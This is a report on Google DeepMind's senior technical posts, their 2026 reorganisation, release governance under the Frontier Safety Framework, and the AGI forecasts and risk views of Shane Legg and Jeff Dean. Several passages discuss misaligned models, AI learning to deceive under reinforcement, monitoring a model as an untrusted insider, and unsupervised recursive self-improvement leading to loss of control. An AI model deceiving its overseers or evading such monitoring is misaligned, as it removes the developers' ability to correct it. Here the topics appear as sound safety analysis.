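# The top technical posts at Google DeepMind: Shane Legg, Jeff Dean, Koray Kavukcuoglu and their views on AGI

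## The posts, what each controls, and how they changed up to 2026

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, builds the Gemini models, which run Google's chatbot and parts of its search engine. The lab's long-standing aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the broad range of cognitive abilities that people have. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the lab and its chief executive until August 2026, described the goal in 2024 as "a system that has human-level cognitive capabilities", according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI systems to develop better successors, with varying amounts of human involvement.

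Until that August, three people held the four top technical posts in Google's AI work. Shane Legg, another co-founder, was Chief AGI Scientist of Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean was chief scientist of Google. Koray Kavukcuoglu was both chief technology officer (CTO) of Google DeepMind and chief AI architect of Google. The posts had very unequal powers, although their titles sound roughly equal, and most of the difference came from how Google put the lab together.

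### Two laboratories become one

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million, according to *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025), and for years it remained a largely autonomous research arm. Legg was its chief scientist. Google also had its own deep learning group, Google Brain, inside its Google Research division. Dean was the senior technical figure on that side and led the company's AI and research work as a whole.

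On 20 April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind. In *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told staff that Hassabis would run the combined lab as chief executive. The rest of Google Research stayed outside the lab under James Manyika, who already ran Google's Technology & Society teams.

Dean became Google's chief scientist, which Pichai called an "elevated role". Two people familiar with the matter told Fortune (2023) that Dean was leaving management and would not oversee large teams. He reported to Pichai rather than to Hassabis, and served as chief scientist to both Google Research and Google DeepMind. His job was to help set the direction of research and to head the most important technical projects, beginning with a series of multimodal models (models that handle images and sound as well as text). That series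 became Gemini, the company's main model, and Dean was one of its original technical leads. His direct line to Pichai and his work on Gemini made the post more than advisory, but it was still closer to an advisory job than an executive one because he had no large department to run.

Hassabis wrote in a second memo, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, that the research leadership team would report to Kavukcuoglu, who had joined DeepMind as a researcher in 2012. That team now included Zoubin Ghahramani, from the Brain side. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new Scientific Board, with members from across the merged groups, to oversee the progress and direction of research. Hassabis gave him no title in the memo, but his duties were executive from the first day of the merged lab. He was CTO by June 2025, though the date of his appointment is uncertain.

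Legg's role is harder to define. Hassabis mentioned him once in the same memo, as one of five people who would settle the membership of the Scientific Board. Legg's title changed from chief scientist to Chief AGI Scientist, most likely at the merger, since that made Dean chief scientist of the lab where Legg had held the title. But neither Pichai nor Hassabis announced the change at the time, and its exact date is unclear. They also didn't assign Legg a model, a product team or a budget, or state whom he reports to. His known formal responsibility is a safety council, described below, that makes recommendations, so his post is the most clearly advisory of the four.

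### The chief AI architect, June 2025

After the merger, Google announced in *The AI opportunity* that the Gemini app team would move into Google DeepMind under Hassabis, so that the people who train the models and the people who run the main consumer product would work in one organisation. Other executives kept control of Search, Cloud, Android and the rest of Google's products.

Pichai responded on 11 June 2025 by making Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect of Google, a new post with the rank of senior vice president. Pichai told staff the job was to "accelerate how we bring our world-leading models into our products". Albergotti reported that Kavukcuoglu had already been doing much of this informally, working with product leaders and telling them what the models would soon be able to do so that they could plan ahead. He was to move from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

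He also kept his old job as CTO. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), he would report to Hassabis as CTO and to Pichai, Hassabis's boss, as chief AI architect. Formally, the architect coordinated products that other people owned, but the post also gave Kavukcuoglu access to Pichai that did not go through Hassabis. Kenrick Cai's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, also for Reuters, cites four people who said that some of the lab's leaders lost influence over the following months while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in shaping Gemini.

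### The reorganisation of 5 August 2026

The double reporting line lasted fourteen months. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Alphabet. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Pichai wrote that the new role would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI, and that he would advise the lab "across models and research". Hassabis called the role strategic and wrote that he was handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to have time for the big picture. Both men described a very senior adviser, and neither named any team at the lab that would still report to Hassabis.

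Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai. Pichai said Kavukcuoglu would oversee the development of the Gemini models, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Hassabis added that Kavukcuoglu would remain chief AI architect. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* excerpted a memo in which Kavukcuoglu wrote that the lab's mission "does not change" and that his primary focus was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap "as we progress toward AGI". He also wrote that the lab had to operate "with absolute intention and velocity".

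Dean left Google the same day, after 27 years, to start a company in which Google is an investor. A Google spokesperson said his departure and Hassabis's change of job were unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

| Post | Holder before 5 August 2026 | Holder after |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis (chief executive) | Koray Kavukcuoglu (senior vice president) |
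| Chair of Google DeepMind | – | Demis Hassabis |
| Chief Scientist of Alphabet | – | Demis Hassabis |
| Chief scientist of Google | Jeff Dean | No successor named |
| CTO of Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | No successor named |
| Chief AI architect of Google | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Koray Kavukcuoglu |
| Chief AGI Scientist, Google DeepMind | Shane Legg | Shane Legg |

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis named a new CTO or a new chief scientist of Google, and neither did Reuters, Fortune or Axios in their coverage over the following week. It is unclear whether Google plans to keep the two posts. Hassabis's Alphabet title resembles Dean's old one, but Pichai did not present him as Dean's successor and described different duties for him.

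Martin Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that these changes made very little difference, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day. Peers is probably right about model development. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had taken it over more than a year earlier, and Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while".

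Google DeepMind no longer has a chief executive and is led by a senior vice president of Google. Three of its engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that they saw this as part of the lab's gradual absorption into Google. A Google spokesperson replied that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. But according to two of Cai's sources, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told an all-hands meeting the day after the announcement that several nontechnical teams were moving from the lab into Google's corporate structure. These moves fit the engineers' account better than the spokesperson's.

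A Google spokesperson also told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for the lab. His authority over resources is less certain. Pichai gave no budget in his memo, and the resource in shortest supply is computing power, above all Google's own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units. The lab and Google's cloud division have been at odds over how to share them, and a source told Cai that senior cloud executives expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the tension. Another influence on these choices appears on no organisation chart. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, holds no executive title, but one of Cai's sources said that he had used his standing to push resources toward particular areas, including recursive self-improvement. (Cai uses the term more narrowly, for the point at which the technology improves without human intervention.)

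### Who decides whether a model is safe enough

Safety decisions, which the August 2026 memos do not cover, go through separate committees. Google DeepMind described two of them in an April 2025 post about its approach to AGI. Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which analysed AGI's risks and recommended safety measures. It worked alongside the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group that reviewed research and projects against Google's AI Principles. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its head of responsibility, co-chaired the second council.

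By early 2026 Google was describing its committees differently. Its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The report also introduces an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, which gives "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Google did not list the members of either body.

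The rules that a release has to satisfy are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, of 17 April. Before the first release of a new frontier model outside Google, staff test it for dangerous abilities in four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- machine learning research and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend)

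They compare the results with two kinds of threshold. A Critical Capability Level is the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A Tracked Capability Level, which the lab introduced in this version, is lower and covers significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches no threshold counts as acceptable. If it reaches one, the developers build safeguards and assess the remaining risk. At a critical level they must also write a safety case, an argument open to scrutiny that the safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level. The model can be released only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

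For machine learning research and misalignment, the same approval also covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as having a model automate AI research. A model reaches the top threshold in this area when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" who work on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost, which amounts to recursive self-improvement without people. Even then, the approval covers only the model's use. For further development, the lab requires only that it has adequately secured the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Small private releases to trusted testers can skip the capability assessment if the governance function accepts the risk.

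This procedure leads to a "governance function" that the lab does not identify. The lab covers governance in a single paragraph of the framework, where it says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and points to the framework's reliance on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. The Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate for this function, given what Google had published two months earlier, but the lab does not confirm it.

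None of the four technical posts is named in the written route. Legg has influence through a council that makes recommendations. Kavukcuoglu probably has more, because he has the final say on releasing flagship models, which is surely a major decision. That is an inference from the spokesperson's remark to Reuters, however, and Google has not said whether he could overrule the forum or the forum could overrule him. Hassabis can advise as chair. A seat on the AGI Futures Council would suit his new role, but Google has not said that he has one.

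The written route appears to have survived the August reorganisation. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google had at first withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and given it only a limited release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assessed the model against the framework's critical and tracked levels. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though models were automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

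In late August Google decided to move the lab's AI responsibility team, which does part of the testing, to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team of about 90 people tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report by Erin Woo. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in the lab, and Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

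King, who leads the team, replied that it would keep its access to the lab, its computing resources and its headcount, and would continue to publish research. Darth Sahara (2026) reported her reply in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, along with Google's explanation that bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products. If King still co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, one of its two chairs now works outside the lab. Google had made the opposite argument in April 2024, when its *Building for our AI future* announced that the company's Responsible AI teams were moving into Google DeepMind to be closer to the people who build the models.

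## Shane Legg, Chief AGI Scientist: his definition of AGI, his forecast and his view of the risk

Legg's influence at Google DeepMind comes mostly from his ideas, several of which are older than the lab. One is the term "artificial general intelligence", which names the lab's goal. He suggested it in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, without knowing that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which Legg co-wrote.

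### The Legg–Hutter measure

Before DeepMind, Legg worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) the two collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then put this definition into mathematical form.

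In their framework, an agent takes actions, and its environment returns observations and rewards. Each reward is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins favour one side, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

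The universal intelligence of an agent is its expected reward added up over all environments, with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from the history so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
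- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

An environment's weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justified this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

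Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure because it excels in a single complex environment, which has little weight, and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher, because it can exploit easy patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score.

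Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical test to approximate it. A deeper difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or formally on a "reference machine". Legg and Hutter argued in 2007 that changing the machine would add only a small constant to the complexities. But a constant of 20 bits, which is small for a program, can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

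Legg later conceded the point in an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, where he called the reference machine a free parameter and an "unresolved part of the whole problem". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that intelligence has to do with performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

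Legg set the free parameter by using human intelligence as the reference point. He told Patel that people know human-level intelligence is possible and have seen how powerful it is, and that a machine that matched it would transform the economy. This choice gave up some of the generality he and Hutter had wanted in 2007, but it allowed researchers to test for AGI.

### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

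Legg told Patel that a machine counts as AGI if it can do the range of mental tasks that people ordinarily can, and that it may also do more. The next month he and a group led by Meredith Ringel Morris published *Levels of AGI*, which rates systems on performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarizes the six levels as running from no AI at level 0 to a system that outperforms all humans at level 5. A "Competent" AGI performs at about the human median on most cognitive tasks. Level 4 requires performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

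Legg simplified the scale in a podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (11 December 2025). He defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories or composing symphonies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes beyond full AGI. According to Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, Legg set the bar for minimal AGI at what most people can do so that it would be neither too high nor too low.

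Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The system must first pass a broad suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people then spend months looking for a weak point, with full access to every detail of the system. If they find none, it counts as minimal AGI. The search is meant to catch a system that does well on known benchmarks but badly elsewhere. Because the search takes months, minimal AGI could exist before anyone could confirm it, and a forecast for the end of 2027 might not be settled until well into 2028.

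The suite for the first stage doesn't fully exist yet. Burnell and colleagues proposed how to build one in March 2026. They divide cognition into ten faculties:

- perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning and memory
- reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others

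A system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same unpublished tasks in each faculty, under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the system's percentile within the human sample for each faculty. A system above the median in all ten would be close to Legg's minimal AGI. But Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

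*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the two men's 2007 measure of intelligence as a loose theoretical grounding for the idea that intelligence continues far above the human level. To count as ASI, a system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must be perhaps ten times faster. The paper describes four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large collectives of agents, and recursive self-improvement. A system at expert level in everything would fall between the paper's AGI and its ASI, roughly where Legg puts full AGI.

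### The forecast, 2011 to 2025

In 2011 an interviewer asked Legg by what years he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe. He answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. On 31 December that year he wrote on his blog that he would "once again leave my prediction for when human level AGI will arrive unchanged". His prediction was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode (most likely year) of 2025.

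He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could handle images, text, video games and a robot arm, came close to that description in 2022, more than two years later than he expected.

Legg told Patel that he had formed these views around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, making algorithms that could use them increasingly valuable. He thought that during the 2020s developers would be able to train a model on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that this would eventually make AGI possible. In October 2023 he said that training on this scale had arrived. "I think there's a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028", he told Patel, adding that he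 wouldn't be surprised if it took longer.

In December 2025 he told Fry that minimal AGI could arrive in about two years. He gave it a 50% chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder.

These figures are less steady than they look. If a forecaster gives even odds of AGI by 2028 and the early years pass without it, the odds for 2028 should fall unless something else has changed the forecaster's mind. We can work out how far they should fall from Legg's 2011 answers, though the calculation is this report's and not his.

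His three percentiles fit a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The median wait is 17 years from the middle of 2011, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 0.67. This curve puts 40.6% of the probability before the end of 2025 and 59.4% after it, including 9.4 percentage points before the middle of 2028. Someone who had kept to the 2011 curve and seen no AGI by the end of 2025 would therefore have put the chance of AGI by mid-2028 at 9.4/59.4, or about 16%.

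| Date | What Legg forecast | His odds | What the 2011 curve left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2028 | 50% |
| October 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 | 27% |
| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | 16% |

So Legg made a large upward revision by repeating "50%". The size of the revision depends on which of his 2011 statements is the starting point. The mean and mode in the blog post describe a narrower curve, with a spread of about 0.37, which gives a probability of roughly 30% as of December 2025. Legg's 50% is well above the figure from either statement.

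Some of the rise may come from an easier target, however. The 2011 question was about "human-level" machine intelligence, a term Legg called vague at the time, while his current forecast is for minimal AGI. If he had something closer to full AGI in mind in 2011, his view has hardly changed. He now expects full AGI in roughly 2031 to 2034. Given no AGI by the end of 2025, his 2011 percentiles imply a median of about 2035, and the narrower blog curve implies about 2030.

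In a paper co-written with Legg, Genewein and colleagues raise a more general objection to such forecasts. They warn that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that a median date may be of little use to decision-makers. They recommend using several models and updating them often. They also acknowledge that human-level AGI may take longer than a few years.

### Extinction and alignment

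Legg was worried about AI well before he co-founded DeepMind. In the 2011 interview he called it his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said it depended on the period. For the year after something like human-level AI, his answer was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." He thought prolonged suffering unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do so efficiently.

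He also expected people, rather than the machine itself, to improve the first human-level system well beyond human ability. He thought the machine would probably improve itself after that, at a speed he couldn't predict. He feared that if researchers took the danger seriously only late, companies and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

In May 2023 Legg and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

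That October, Legg told Patel that trying to contain or limit a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy", so developers had to make it ethical from the start. He wanted it to reason like a person facing a hard moral choice, who doesn't act on the first thing that comes to mind. He compared a language model's immediate answer to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, which is fast and intuitive thinking, as opposed to the slow, deliberate thinking of System 2. Legg wanted the AI to list its options, use a model of the world to predict the results of each, judge them against ethical principles and then choose. People would set the principles and keep checking the reasoning.

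Patel objected that a capable system would understand many ethical codes, including ones its developers abhor, and that the main difficulty was making it follow the right one. Legg replied that developers should state the principles and verify that the system applied them at least as consistently as a group of human experts. Patel asked whether rewarding good behaviour might teach the system to deceive. Legg agreed that reinforcement had "some dangerous aspects" and said that checking how the system reasoned was more robust.

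This is only a partial answer. It requires that people can read the system's reasoning, that this reasoning actually determines the decision, and that the checkers can follow a system more capable than they are. Legg recognized some of these problems and pointed to work at the lab in which AI systems debate an answer and help people judge it. He was still using Kahneman's distinction to discuss AI safety in the December 2025 podcast.

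### The April 2025 safety paper

The lab's fuller plan is in Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper with Legg among its authors. They sort severe harms into four areas:

- misuse, where a user deliberately has the system cause harm
- misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend
- mistakes, where the system does not know that its actions will cause harm
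- structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or AI systems with no single one at fault

The plan covers misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering can handle most mistakes, and that structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply alone. They also put off the novel risks of superintelligence. They plan for a system at level 4 of *Levels of AGI*, well above minimal AGI, and find it "plausible" that developers will build such systems by 2030. They therefore prefer measures that a lab could quickly add to the way it already trains models.

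Against misuse, they rely on the tests in the Frontier Safety Framework, restricted access to dangerous abilities, and protection of the model's weights from theft. Against misalignment, they propose two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people supervise tasks they couldn't judge unaided. In case this fails, the lab treats the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can reach. This second line is close to the containment Legg doubted in 2023, though here it is only a fallback.

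Much of this depends on continuity, the assumption that AI abilities will not jump suddenly without a comparable jump in computing power or research effort. If that holds, the lab can find flaws in its methods on weaker systems first. Shah and colleagues think progress could still be fast in calendar time, because AI that automates research could set off a runaway feedback loop and leave people very little time to react.

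In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) raise a problem for any plan of this kind. They accept that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people with bad aims. Shah and colleagues partly answer this by proposing to restrict access and monitor users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend similar measures but put particular weight on good governance. Shah and colleagues say technical work is only half of what is needed and leave the rest to others.

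### The DeepMind Institute

Legg took on part of that wider discussion on 16 September 2026, when Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute. He is its managing editor and one of its three directors, alongside Hassabis and Manyika. This is his clearest known executive duty, although it involves running a publication.

The institute publishes essays on AGI and its consequences by researchers inside and outside Google. It aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public, according to Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. The early essays on the DeepMind Institute site cover economic policy, utopian thought and the case for keeping AI reasoning readable, as Legg's 2023 proposal requires. According to a disclaimer, the essays are not Google's official view. The contributors don't all share Legg's picture of AGI as a single agent. A week after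 the launch, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggested that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model.

Around the launch of the DeepMind Institute, Legg told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not outpace safety controls (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). He called a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow but not pause the release of frontier models "worth considering". He also said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived.

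In their launch essay, the three directors define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. They name cyber attacks and biological risks as present concerns, and loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one. They concede that current systems get some simple things wrong but expect developers to fix this soon. According to the account of the essay in *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026), the systems also lack consistency and creativity.

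Three years earlier, Legg had described similar gaps to Patel. He said that models were unreliable about facts and had nothing like episodic memory, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. He thought real creativity would require searching through many possibilities. His example was move 37, played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The program had rated the move as unlikely for a human player, and found that it was strong only by searching ahead.

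## The chief scientist posts: Jeff Dean at Google until August 2026, Demis Hassabis at Alphabet since

Jeff Dean joined Google in 1999, when it had about 20 people, according to the technology news site GeekWire. His standing there came from the systems he built. With Sanjay Ghemawat, he designed MapReduce and BigTable, software that spreads a calculation or a database over thousands of ordinary computers. In 2011 he helped found Google Brain.

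The next year the group trained a neural network 60 times larger than any before it, on 16,000 processor cores. Dean recalled in *LIVE*, a Sequoia Capital podcast from May 2025, that the results convinced the group that bigger networks would keep working better. Running them for users would take a lot of computing power, so in 2013 he helped start the Tensor Processing Unit programme. The first of these chips only ran trained models, and the second could train them too. He worked on Gemini a decade later.

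### Forecasts without a date for AGI

Dean has given no year or probability for AGI, and he usually avoids the term. He said on the Moonshot Podcast in August 2025 that people define it too differently for the question to be useful. But he also said that models were already "better than the average person at most tasks" that involve no physical activity, as Storyboard18 reported, arguing that most people are not very good at a task they have never tried. He did not think the models matched the best experts.

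This sounds close to Legg's minimal AGI, but four months later Legg still thought it had not arrived. The two men applied different tests. Dean compared the models with a beginner and counted success at most tasks as enough, while Legg's test rules out a system that fails at any ordinary task.

Dean has been more willing to put dates on particular abilities. When asked at the Sequoia event how far away an AI was that could work around the clock at the level of a junior engineer, he said it was "probably possible in the next year-ish". Besides writing code, he said, it would need to run tests, track down performance problems and learn engineers' tools, partly by reading the documentation. He was about right, since coding agents were doing all of this by the spring of 2026, often for hours without help. He also predicted that robots would start to do some 20 useful things in a messy room within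 a year or two, which means by May 2027 at the latest.

His other dated predictions come from Patel's interview with him and Noam Shazeer, then a co-lead of Gemini, released in February 2025. It was recorded about two months earlier, since Dean mentioned a December 2024 conference as having been "last week." Dean hoped that a researcher could soon ask a system to explore an idea from a paper with some variation, look over the code it wrote and tell it to run the experiment. He thought a lot of progress on this was plausible within one or two years. When Patel complained that he was underselling the idea, Dean answered, "I just don't like to hype things that aren't done yet." Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a partial automation of AI research that is roughly what he had pictured.

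One of Dean's forecasts is harder to score. He said that models could break a problem into five to ten steps, and that they succeeded on a ten-step problem about 80% of the time. He expected that in two or three generations they would manage 100 to 1,000 steps and succeed 90% of the time. If every step had to work and no mistake could be repaired, the error rate per step would have to fall roughly 20 to 200 times, from about 2.2% to between 0.1% and 0.01%. Agents do now work through hundreds of steps, partly by noticing and repairing their mistakes, but nobody keeps a standard count of steps that could be used to check the 90%.

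### Self-improving systems

Patel also asked about a feedback loop in which each Gemini model helps design the next, shortening the time between generations from two years to a few months and then to one month. Dean said researchers already try many ideas on small problems, test the promising ones at medium and then large scale, and add those that still work to the recipe for the next model. He suggested vetting 100,000 ideas on problems a thousandth of the full size. He said the process might run 100 times faster if researchers were "gently steering" an automated search instead of managing each experiment. Dean thought better algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and scale to the gains between generations, so a faster search would matter a great deal.

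But parts of the loop would stay slow. Shazeer pointed out that experiments at the largest scale do not speed up, since each is a one-off that people have to puzzle over. Chip development would also limit the pace. Designing a chip took about 150 people 12 to 18 months. Dean hoped automation would cut this to a few people and far less time, but manufacturing would still take three to five months. Patel asked whether capabilities could nonetheless explode toward the end. Shazeer said "quite possibly". Dean said "yeah" and moved on to how unreliable the models still were, so it is unclear how likely he thought it was.

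He was more definite about control. He said a system could explore research ideas as long as a person decided which results went into the core code. Developers would benefit from a system that improves itself under supervision, "without necessarily letting the system go full-on self-improving". He called safety an engineering problem and compared it to aircraft software, which has a good record despite the risks of flying. Patel objected that nobody puts a 737 in a box with a lot of computers and gets back version 1,000 two years later. Shazeer replied that models could check one another, because analysing text is easier than generating it. Patel answered that AI systems would eventually write much of the checkers' code too.

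Dean's safeguard is weakest where a person decides which changes to accept. A search that runs 100 times faster produces far more changes to review, so reviewers will be more tempted to approve them on the score alone. Dean also mentioned that a company can control a model that people reach through its own interface. That helps against misuse by customers, but not with a self-improving system, which a lab would run internally.

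### His view of risk

Dean and eight co-authors set out a broader view in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024). They warned that AI researchers risked splitting between a laissez-faire attitude and calls for overregulation, and argued that practitioners should deliberately work for the common good. They proposed 18 milestones for this work and preferred systems that take over drudgery and help people do their jobs. The paper is mainly about employment, education, health care and similar matters, and loss of control is at most a side issue.

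Dean brought up the paper when Patel asked about a fast feedback loop that ends in a misaligned system. He placed himself "somewhere in the middle" between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. He said policy and technical safeguards should steer development away from a future in which computers take over. He has given no probability for loss of control or for extinction.

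He talks more readily about misuse, and gave Patel the examples of misinformation and automated hacking. He signed the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. In the interview he praised Google's AI Principles. These ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms until February 2025, when Google removed those commitments. A year later, when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, Dean wrote on X that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment and chills free expression. In March 2026 he signed a court brief with employees of Google and OpenAI that supported Anthropic against the department.

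### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Dean's best-known clash over AI risk came in December 2020, when he led Google's AI research but was not yet chief scientist. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. They argued that ever-larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from training data too vast for anyone to document, and produce fluent text that readers mistake for a sign of understanding.

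Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for doing so, including an account of who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter calling the episode research censorship. They accused Google of suppressing criticism of a technology it was selling, and of using a review process in a way it normally did not. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google Brain, said reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

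Dean replied in an email to staff that the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it fell short of Google's standard. He said it ignored too much relevant research, including work on more efficient models and ways to reduce bias. He had a point about energy. In 2021 he, David Patterson and several colleagues published calculations showing that a widely cited estimate of the emissions from designing a model, which Gebru's paper had used, was 88 times too high.

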